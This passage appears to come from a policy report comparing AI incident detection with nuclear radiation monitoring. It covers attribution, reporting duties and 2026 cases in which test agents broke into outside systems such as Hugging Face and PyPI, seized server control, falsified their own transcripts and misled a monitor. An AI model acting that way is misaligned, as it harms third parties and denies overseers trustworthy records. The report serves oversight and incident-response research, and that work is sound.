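- Known physics leads back towards a source, and any laboratory with the readings can repeat the calculation.

Some releases fail one or more of these conditions. Xenon from medical-isotope plants, for example, is not specific, and the Nyonoksa plume may hardly have crossed a border. AI incidents vary even more, so each kind needs to be tested against the conditions separately.

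### Whether AI emits anything

The case against any equivalent is that running an AI model releases no characteristic substance into the air. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and running it means doing arithmetic with them on computer chips. If a model fails badly and the company stays silent, no instrument in another country will detect the failure. Outsiders would then have to rely on what the company told them, unless it let inspectors in.

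Many writers have dismissed the IAEA as a model for AI oversight because of differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of states, according to Krawec (2026). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* examines 24 of the agency's verification tools and finds that several do not depend on measuring radioactivity, including the analysis of public sources and voluntary reporting by states. Some of the nuclear system can therefore carry over to AI. But a voluntary report is the responsible party's own account, and public sources consist partly of what companies choose to publish, so neither provides an independent measurement like the one from the filter in Stockholm.

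An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can browse websites, run code and send messages as well as produce text. When it contacts someone else's computer, that computer usually makes its own record. A web server typically logs the time, the page requested, the sender's network address and the visiting software's description of itself. If the agent logs in, the record also includes an account name or access key, and if it edits a public page, the page's history keeps the text. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, advises companies to rely on these logs and to treat an agent's own account of what it did as a claim rather than evidence.

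Such logs meet two of the conditions well. The developer cannot delete an entry on another organisation's server, and the servers are often abroad. In 2026, agents run by the American company OpenAI left traces on a German programming wiki and an Australian government portal. Unlike a radioactive plume, however, an agent may be able to alter the record of its activity if it gains control of the machine that keeps the log.

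A radioactive plume crosses borders and passes over many instruments, so if one government withholds its readings, another country may have its own. An AI agent's request goes to a single machine, and if the owner never reads the log or decides to keep quiet, there may be no other record. Most server logs are private, and a company that has suffered a break-in has reasons not to publish them.

Outsiders also have trouble telling an AI incident from ordinary traffic, because websites constantly receive automated visits from search engines, spammers and programs that copy their pages, and no monitoring network records what is normal. On the German wiki, a moderator noticed the agents' first pages on 2 June and removed them as spam, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. This was reasonable given what the moderator could see. The moderator had detected the incident but could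 not identify it, much like the staff at Forsmark who spent a morning looking for a leak in their own plant.

### Why a log rarely identifies the model

Even someone who recognises an agent's traces on their own system usually cannot say whose agent it was. They would have to trace it from a network address to the company that owns the address, often a cloud provider renting out computers, then to the customer who rented the computer, and finally to the model the customer was running. Anyone can look up who owns an address, but the provider does not have to tell outsiders who its customer is, and the customer does not have to tell them which model it ran.

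The German wiki incident was unusually easy to attribute. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that public server logs pointed to Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue was proof, since anyone can choose an account name and Azure has many customers. Together they made a good case that OpenAI was responsible, which the company confirmed on 5 September. As with Chernobyl, outside evidence pointed to the responsible party and an admission settled the matter.

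Outsiders can learn less from most traces. Volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could read the agents' posts, but for most of the newly found sites they could not tell which company was running the agents, and much of the activity has not been independently confirmed. Some clues are misleading. Requests that a researcher linked to the same agents appeared in Vanderbilt University's public web statistics, with one user's access key visible, according to another Fortune article (2026). An access key normally shows which customer made a request, so if an agent uses someone else's key, the log identifies the wrong person.

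The comparison with radiation is weakest when outsiders try to trace an incident to its source. In 2017, several teams could repeat the calculation that traced the release to the southern Urals, regardless of what Russia said. The last steps in tracing an AI agent depend on business records, and the developer whose account is in question holds the final one. A court or regulator might obtain those records, but a volunteer or foreign scientist could not.

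GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance research organisation, recommends that governments require more reliable agent attribution. Developers could digitally sign their agents' requests, as CTBTO stations sign their spectra, so the receiving server could check who was responsible. Signatures would help with agents that stray while using their normal connection. They would do little about an agent that reached the internet by another route, or one run by a criminal, because those requests would arrive unsigned, like most other traffic. Unsigned requests would become suspicious only if nearly all legitimate agents signed theirs.

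### Misuse, theft, products, training and laboratories

When a criminal or a government uses a model to write fraudulent e-mails or malicious software, the results reach victims in many countries, and the sender cannot recall them. The victims and the security firms they hire hold the evidence. That evidence does not prove a model was used, because a person could have written the same message or program, and nobody knows how much of this material AI produces. Investigators may find the criminal without establishing which model the criminal used. If it was a commercial service, its operator may have the conversations on file. If the criminal downloaded a model with published weights and ran it privately, the developer has no record.

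The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may not be able to tell whether someone misused the agent or it acted on its own. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI.) Both kinds of intrusion could leave identical entries in the victim's log. Telling them apart would require the instructions given to the agent, which the victim does not have.

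Theft of a model leaves even less for outsiders to measure. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A gigabit-per-second connection would copy it in a little over two hours and leave the original unchanged. The developer's or its cloud provider's network records might show the transfer, but nobody else would notice the theft. The copy may cross a border, but whoever receives it would want to hide it. If the thief later sold access to the model, testers could compare its answers with the original's. Similar answers would be weak evidence of theft, though, because developers sometimes train one model on the output of another.

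Harm from a product that people use openly is much easier to trace, because the user usually knows which product it was. If a coding agent deletes its user's files, the damage is on the user's own computer, in whatever country that is. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected conversations that users had posted online, which required no cooperation from the companies. It notes that a shared link to a chatbot conversation is reliable because the user cannot doctor it. But the link normally leads to the developer's own website, so the developer could remove the page. A screenshot is independent of the developer, but the user can fake it. An investigator would therefore want both, and should save a copy of the linked page immediately.

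Product traces often lack a background level for comparison. A hundred posted complaints mean little without the number of ordinary conversations, and people who post are not typical users. Someone who came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot might also have come to harm without it. Outsiders can confidently identify the product from a trace, but they can seldom tell from one conversation whether it caused the harm.

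The closest AI equivalent to a release of radiation is the heat from large-scale training. A site with 100,000 AI chips, each drawing about a kilowatt, uses about 100 megawatts before cooling, and nearly all of that leaves the building as heat. The developer cannot prevent this, and although the heat does not drift to a neighbour's instruments, a satellite can pass over the site without the developer's permission. Krawec lists satellite photographs, radar and thermal images of data centres as a subject for future research, so it is too early to say how well they would work.

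Heat would show only how hard the chips were working. Like a Geiger-Müller tube, which counts radiation without identifying its source, a thermal image could not distinguish training a new model from running an old one for millions of customers. A developer could also spread the work over several sites. Electricity companies and chip sellers hold better records, but they would usually be in the same country as the site or have a contract to protect. Outsiders could identify undeclared work only if there were a declaration to compare it with. Krawec rates the feasibility of detailed inventories of data-centre hardware, modelled on those that states give the IAEA for nuclear material, as low for now because no central body has the power to demand them.

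A failure that stays inside the laboratory meets none of the conditions. If an agent switches off the program that monitors it, and staff notice and stop it, the developer's logs may describe the event in detail, but it leaves no trace outside. The American definition still counts this as a control incident, and rightly, because the same behaviour could do damage elsewhere. According to TechRadar's article, four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. On those figures, outsiders who read every relevant log outside the developers' own could have found about 15. The rest came to light only because the developers reported them. The article's own tally of all cases is over 80, without a breakdown.

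Outside auditors can narrow this gap, and the American guidance encourages developers to work with them. But a developer can refuse or limit an auditor's access to its records, so an audit is more like an IAEA visit than like air monitoring in a neighboring country.

| Incident | Trace | Who holds it | How specific it is | Does it identify the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acting on other people's systems | Server logs, edits, files left behind | The owner of each system it reached | Often shows automated activity, but looks like spam or ordinary hacking | Sometimes the cloud provider, seldom the developer or model |
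| Criminal or state misuse | Messages, malicious software | Victims and security firms | Low, since a person could have produced it | Perhaps the criminal, rarely the model |
| Theft of a model | Network records of the copying | The developer or its cloud provider | Low from outside, even if the thief sells access | Rarely |
| Harm through a deployed product | Conversations, screenshots, damage | Users, and the developer | High for the product, low for the cause of the harm | Yes, the product |
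| Undeclared large-scale training | Heat, electricity use, chip deliveries | Satellite operators, utilities, chip sellers | Low, since other computing looks similar | The site and perhaps its owner, but not the model |
| Failure inside the laboratory | Internal logs | The developer | High | Yes, but only to people with access |

### Who has to report, and to whom

In three of the six cases the developer is one of the holders of the trace, and in the other three the trace rarely shows which model was involved. Legal duties to report therefore matter more for AI than for radiation. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) summarises the American state laws as of November, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the European deadlines.

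| Jurisdiction | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
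| New York and Illinois | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |
| US federal government | Developers, to federal agencies | None in law | Voluntary |

The EU's reporting duty has the strongest enforcement. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for providing incomplete information. When OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The IAEA has no comparable power under the Early Notification Convention.

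The definition of a serious incident is the weak point. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Agents that pass messages to each other on a neglected wiki do not obviously cause any of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Commentators disagree even about the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta consider it arguably outside the definition, while *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

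The European duties also apply only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one it had never released. Whether the law applies can therefore depend on which model was acting, and outsiders can seldom tell that from their logs.

The American state laws set a higher threshold. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet theirs, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met it. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in September, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that there is no single federal law on the subject. Bills that would create a federal duty have stalled in Congress.

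In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and assigned a defence official to design the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). But *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin) points out that the task force is not a regulator and that its recommendations would need enforceable measures behind them. The October guidance from the three agencies asks developers to share information on control incidents and near-misses, which makes it broader than any of the laws, but it is voluntary.

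Reporting deadlines generally run from when the developer discovers an incident. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and such a deadline would not have started running during that time. People who find traces of an incident on their own systems could start it earlier by telling the developer, if the developer has a way to receive reports. The American guidance recommends that developers set up channels for them.

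Developers also have a reason to write as little as they can. A report that says what failed and when engineers knew helps other laboratories avoid the same mistake, but Hoefer notes that it would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. This would probably produce fuller reports, though someone would still have to check them.

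### Whether one state must warn another

All these duties require a company to report to an authority in the jurisdiction that imposes them. China also requires companies to report incidents, and as of July 2025 it and the EU were the only jurisdictions with such a mandate for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Australia is considering a mandate after the OpenAI breach there, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. But a country may have no right to a warning when a foreign AI agent enters its systems. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, by e-mail to a general public inbox.

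The nearest thing to an arrangement between governments is the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing it as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). The channel is meant for rapid warnings about serious incidents, but no published threshold defines "serious", and the announcement does not create a treaty obligation.

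A separate statement led by France, also non-binding, promises "early warning systems" for serious cyber and control incidents. Its supporters include Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The Early Notification Convention requires states to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but no treaty in force appears to require this for AI incidents.

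Such a treaty would also depend on governments knowing what had happened. Lee and Hedlin argue that neither American nor Chinese companies currently supply the information the channel would have to carry. The Early Notification Convention has the same weakness, since it requires a state to share only the data it has. The Soviet government, though, could send two officials to look at the reactor. A government that learned of an AI incident from a foreign website's logs might first have to find out which of its companies to ask.

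## Who noticed first in the AI incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name the agents' developer, because the company did not know who it was. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability internally when they attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

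### Two companies, one intrusion

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off about two days later, on Monday 13 July, according to a summary of its later timeline on Dubach's website. An AI-assisted monitoring system had raised the alarm by linking signals that staff might otherwise have missed. Hugging Face promised that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. It had also told law enforcement by the time it published its account.

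Hugging Face's staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. These showed the sequence of actions and the credentials the agents had touched, but not which model was used. Hugging Face considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. In both cases it assumed an attacker who wanted to break in, although nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

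On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems, and staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own investigation, and it reported that it had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

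Hugging Face had a clue to the source. It is unclear how early its staff found the server's name or whether they understood what it meant. The credentials confirmed the link because they appeared in both companies' records.

OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Delangue later asked OpenAI to release the agents' own records with sensitive parts removed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face had logged 17,000 events but still needed OpenAI's records to learn what the agents had been trying to do.

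### Had OpenAI noticed?

Within a week of the admission, Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and told the FBI. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, and that staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. OpenAI had said in its 21 July statement that its security team discovered the activity internally.

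OpenAI's technical report of 26 August supports Reuters on the dates. It says the alert came on 19 July and that OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, both after the public announcement and after Hugging Face had told law enforcement. The report also supports OpenAI's claim that its own monitoring raised the alarm. But the alert concerned something the agents did inside OpenAI on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and OpenAI writes that this activity was not part of that attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert would not have gone off.

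Some retellings claim more than the evidence supports. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, writes that OpenAI discovered the breach only after the FBI became involved, and that its staff were reading Hugging Face's blog to learn what their own model had done. The FBI did hear first, but Reuters could not establish what prompted OpenAI to look at its logs, and no published evidence shows that the FBI played any part in that. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) keeps to the order of events.

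It would also be wrong to say that OpenAI had noticed nothing before July. Its staff had seen signs of trouble three times:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
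- On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of them in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

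The outside investigation examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration rather than who noticed first. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked from more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in a run. They confirm that the attack began on 11 July and estimate that 700 agents took part. OpenAI limited the period under review to 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation from the scope. The three did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

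OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators say that, apart from what they mark in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that their editing was influenced by a wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. The evidence on when OpenAI noticed therefore comes from the company and from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The two accounts agree closely enough to conclude that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, although OpenAI had already seen the behaviour that led to it.

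### What developers found in their own records

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to review transcripts of its own hacking tests. It began the review on 23 July and stopped the tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It began notifying the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

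The three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The complaint is hard to refute, since the review began two days after another company's disclosure.

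Nearly all the delay came before the discovery. Anthropic then took three days to start telling the victims and three more to tell the public, so a legal deadline that runs from discovery would have been easy to meet.

The review missed one case because the AI agent Anthropic had used to pick out runs that might have had internet access overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR's planned external investigation, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September.

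Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million (about 2%), and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Milder cases may exist, and the model would not have reviewed a run whose transcript showed no signs of internet access.

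Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, because Claude had believed it was inside a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Further tests suggested that the model in one incident had disregarded good evidence that its targets were real. Outsiders could not have corrected the July version, because they had no transcripts. Anthropic has since published one, and it has agreed to give METR wide access to the rest for at least eight weeks.

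A transcript is weaker evidence than a filter, though, because the system under investigation helps write it. At OpenAI, some agents researched ways to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all were small. Anthropic tested whether new monitoring software would have caught its incidents. One type of monitor would have missed the most worrying of them because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

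OpenAI's investigation found victims besides Hugging Face. On 28 July the company said that its agents had used four accounts at four other services during the attack. The same day, the technology chief of one of these services, Modal, confirmed that the agents had broken into a customer's assets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). According to the August report, agents in unrelated training runs had also used access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users on 13 and 26 May, which the public learned three months later. OpenAI has no evidence that this token use led to the July attack.

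It is less clear who noticed first in the Australian case. OpenAI sent a notice 84 days after its agents broke into a government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The notice suggests that OpenAI knew before the portal's operators did, but it doesn't prove that the operators had not already detected the break-in.

### Outsiders who saw part of an incident

In one of Anthropic's three July cases, an outside system reacted weeks or months before Anthropic did. A Claude model had uploaded a harmful software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it, but nothing identified the package as the work of a model under test. Anthropic found out about the upload only when it read the transcript.

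The German wiki case was similar. The moderator removed the agents' first pages 95 days before OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Neither the moderator nor PyPI had any reason to tell anyone else.

A tester already knows which model is involved because it chose the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents during outside testers' evaluations, the first of them at the same institute.

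The institute is independent of both developers, so neither could have kept its findings from the British government, but it was involved in the incidents because it set up and ran the tests. Its report is like one from a laboratory that has had an accident with someone else's material. Anyone checking how the institute supervised the tests would need its records as well as the developer's.

### The nearest case to a dispute with a state

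None of the incidents above involved conflicting accounts from a government and an outsider. The closest case is from 2025 and concerns deliberate misuse. On 13 November of that year, Anthropic publicly reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations worldwide, succeeding in a few cases. The company had noticed suspicious activity about two months earlier, in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts, and informed the victims and the authorities. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement.

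The denial resembles Russia's answer about the ruthenium cloud, but this time outsiders had no measurements of their own to test it with. Only Anthropic held the conversations and account records behind its case. It did not publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security firms could have looked for in their own logs, and it did not name the victims, so nobody could ask them for their logs. Anthropic noticed first because the attackers were using its product. This made it a well-placed witness, but it had also argued publicly for tighter limits on selling AI chips to China.

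The attribution may well be right, since Anthropic expressed high confidence in it and Beijing offered no evidence for its denial. But readers have to weigh a company's word against a government's, whereas in 1986 people had independent evidence from the Swedish filter.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the July intrusion would have caused an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. On 16 July Hugging Face could not have ruled out that it had. If the agents' developer had then stayed silent, investigators would have had a server name, some stolen credentials and the accounts the agents had passed through. These might have led them to a company, but a government could have denied the link by saying that somebody had planted the name. There was no need for that argument, because OpenAI admitted that the agents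 were its own.

### Nine cases counted

The table leaves out the Australian portal, for which the 84-day delay is the only firm figure.

| Case | When it happened | First to see something | First to name the developer publicly | Victim or government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | September 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September | Anthropic | Within about ten days | 13 November 2025 |
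| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | Anthropic | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Two Claude intrusions found in July (two cases) | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Claude's package on PyPI | April 2026 or later | PyPI's automatic systems, within about an hour | Anthropic | From 27 July | 30 July |
| German wiki | From about 2 June 2026 | Wiki moderator, 2 June | Outside researchers | The moderator saw it directly | By 5 September |
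| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI | Police by 16 July | Intrusion 16 July, source 21 July |
| Four accounts at other services | About 9–13 July 2026 | OpenAI, from 19 July | OpenAI | From late July | 28 July |
| UK test of Claude Mythos 5 | By 4 August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute is a government body | 4 August |

Developers were the first to notice something in five of the nine cases, the affected party in two, and somebody else in two. Adding the Australian portal would probably make it six of ten for the developers. Developers were even more often the first to identify whose model it was, in seven of the nine cases. These include Hugging Face and PyPI, where an outsider had seen the activity earlier. The exceptions are the wiki, where account names revealed the agents, and the British test.

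These figures depend on what counts as noticing and who counts as affected. If OpenAI's warnings of May and June count as noticing, the Hugging Face case moves into the developers' column. If PyPI counts as an affected party, victims noticed first in three cases instead of two. Either way, outsiders sometimes see an intrusion first but rarely know whose model caused it.

Most of the dates come from company announcements. No state has reported any of these incidents as the Early Notification Convention requires for a nuclear accident, and the British institute is the only government body in the table that published its own findings. Hugging Face is also a company, but as the victim it had little reason to protect the developer. Nobody outside the developer has yet confirmed the discovery date in cases that only the developer saw. A company that wanted to look prompt could choose which internal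 event to call the discovery, as the difference between OpenAI's May sighting and its July alert shows.

All nine cases involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This may depend more on who searched and published than on whose models misbehave. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies, and wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Four of the cases that developers noticed first came from searches that began after Hugging Face had caught the agents. A developer that has never searched would contribute no cases to the table, whatever its models had done.

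The number of undetected cases can only be guessed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, because a small overlap means that many escaped both catches. Developers found six of the nine cases by searching their own records or accounts, and outsiders saw something in four. Only the PyPI package is in both groups, so the estimate is 6 × 4 ÷ 1, or 24 cases in all. If OpenAI's internal alert counts as an independent discovery of the Hugging Face attack, the overlap is two and the estimate falls to 7 × 4 ÷ 2, or 14. The method assumes that every case is equally easy to find, which is false here, and reclassifying a single case changes the estimate by ten. Both estimates are probably too low, since incidents that leave no trace in a transcript and do no visible damage would escape both kinds of search.

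## Monitoring AI from outside: public transcripts, incident databases and satellite images

Most of the incidents counted above came to light because a developer searched its own records or a victim noticed an intruder. Some organisations look for AI incidents without relying on either, by collecting what users post online or what newspapers report. Satellites can also photograph the buildings where developers run their models.

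### How 3.4 million posts became 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a policy institute in London, runs the Loss of Control Observatory. The Observatory uses public posts on X (formerly Twitter) to look for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its user or developer did not intend. It also looks for related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

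Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who built the Observatory, searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They kept the 3,391,950 that mentioned an AI system, contained a word suggesting deception or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, then discarded posts that clearly had nothing to do with AI misbehaviour. This left 183,420 posts, about 5%.

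A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the screenshots and scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A claim without evidence got 2, and a screenshot that could just as well show an ordinary error got 3. Posts scoring 5 or more counted as credible, meaning that the evidence was clear and an ordinary error was the less likely explanation. About one post in 205 reached 5, or 895 in total. After software merged posts about the same event and the team checked 14 widely shared cases by hand, 698 incidents remained.

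Most of the incidents were minor, and 516 scored 5. The only one to score 8 involved an AI agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In another case, a coding agent deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' submitted work.

### How far to trust the scores

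Two human experts rated 52 posts by the same rules to check the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude agreed with their joint score at 0.77, the highest of the nine models tested.

This doesn't mean that Claude scores better than a person, because a joint score averages out some of each reviewer's mistakes and is easier to match than a single reviewer's score. The team also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, and a model chosen this way usually does somewhat worse on new material.

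The test is also too small to show how many of the 895 credible reports are false. A scorer that wrongly passed 0.2% of the unfounded reports would let through about 370, two fifths of the total. Even if all 52 test posts had been unfounded and Claude had rejected every one, its true error rate could still have been as high as 6%. Checking a random sample of the 895 by hand would directly estimate the share that are false. The threshold matters too, since raising it from 5 to 6 would cut the count from 698 to 182.

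Scoring errors probably do not explain the trend, however. The Observatory found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise, while the reports that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were false, the same error rate would have produced only about 111 false incidents in the last month, leaving more than 200 unexplained. Negative posts about AI in general rose only 1.3-fold, so growing annoyance with AI does not explain the rise either.

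### The missing total

A radiation monitoring station records how much air passes through its filter, but the Observatory doesn't know how many conversations and agent tasks took place. During those five months, developers released several models designed to work as agents, as well as OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent. If people ran five times as many agents in the last month as in the first, the rate of misbehaviour did not change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of greater use, a greater tendency to scheme and changes in what people report. AI developers have most of the usage figures that would help.

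The Observatory compares itself to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects from patients and doctors. Those reports are often unverified too, but a sudden cluster can reveal a dangerous drug. A medicines regulator has the advantage, though, of being able to find out roughly how many people took the drug.

Later figures are harder to interpret because only news reports of them are available. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record, which is true only if July's exact total was above the 319 incidents counted in the 32 days to 12 March or the method had changed.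 June's total was probably not much over 150, so the count seems to have fallen by about half in the spring before rising again.

The July rise also coincided with OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That news may have made users more alert to odd behaviour and more likely to post about it. The original study used the total number of reports to check for this kind of effect, but Eastern Eye gives no such total for July.

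### Fakes, and incidents that nobody posts

The scoring model marks down jokes, advertisements and implausible claims to keep out edited screenshots, which removes careless fakes but not convincing ones. Investigators can confirm individual cases from other sources. In the matplotlib case, the maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner published its instructions, which did not tell it to attack anyone. Such checking takes time, and nobody has published it for all 698 cases.

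A genuine transcript can also mislead. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions, but to an outside reader this looks much like disobedience. Some posts rely on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The Observatory's examples also include models that mistook an ordinary conversation for a test and adjusted their behaviour, so what a model writes can give a false picture.

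The larger gap is that most of the cases in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work. An employee of a bank or hospital may have to keep transcripts confidential, and someone with less technical knowledge may not realise that anything unusual has happened. Users also cannot report deception they never notice. The Observatory's counts are therefore probably too low, and they may miss the most skilful deceptions altogether. A fall in the count could mean that models had become more honest or better at hiding things.

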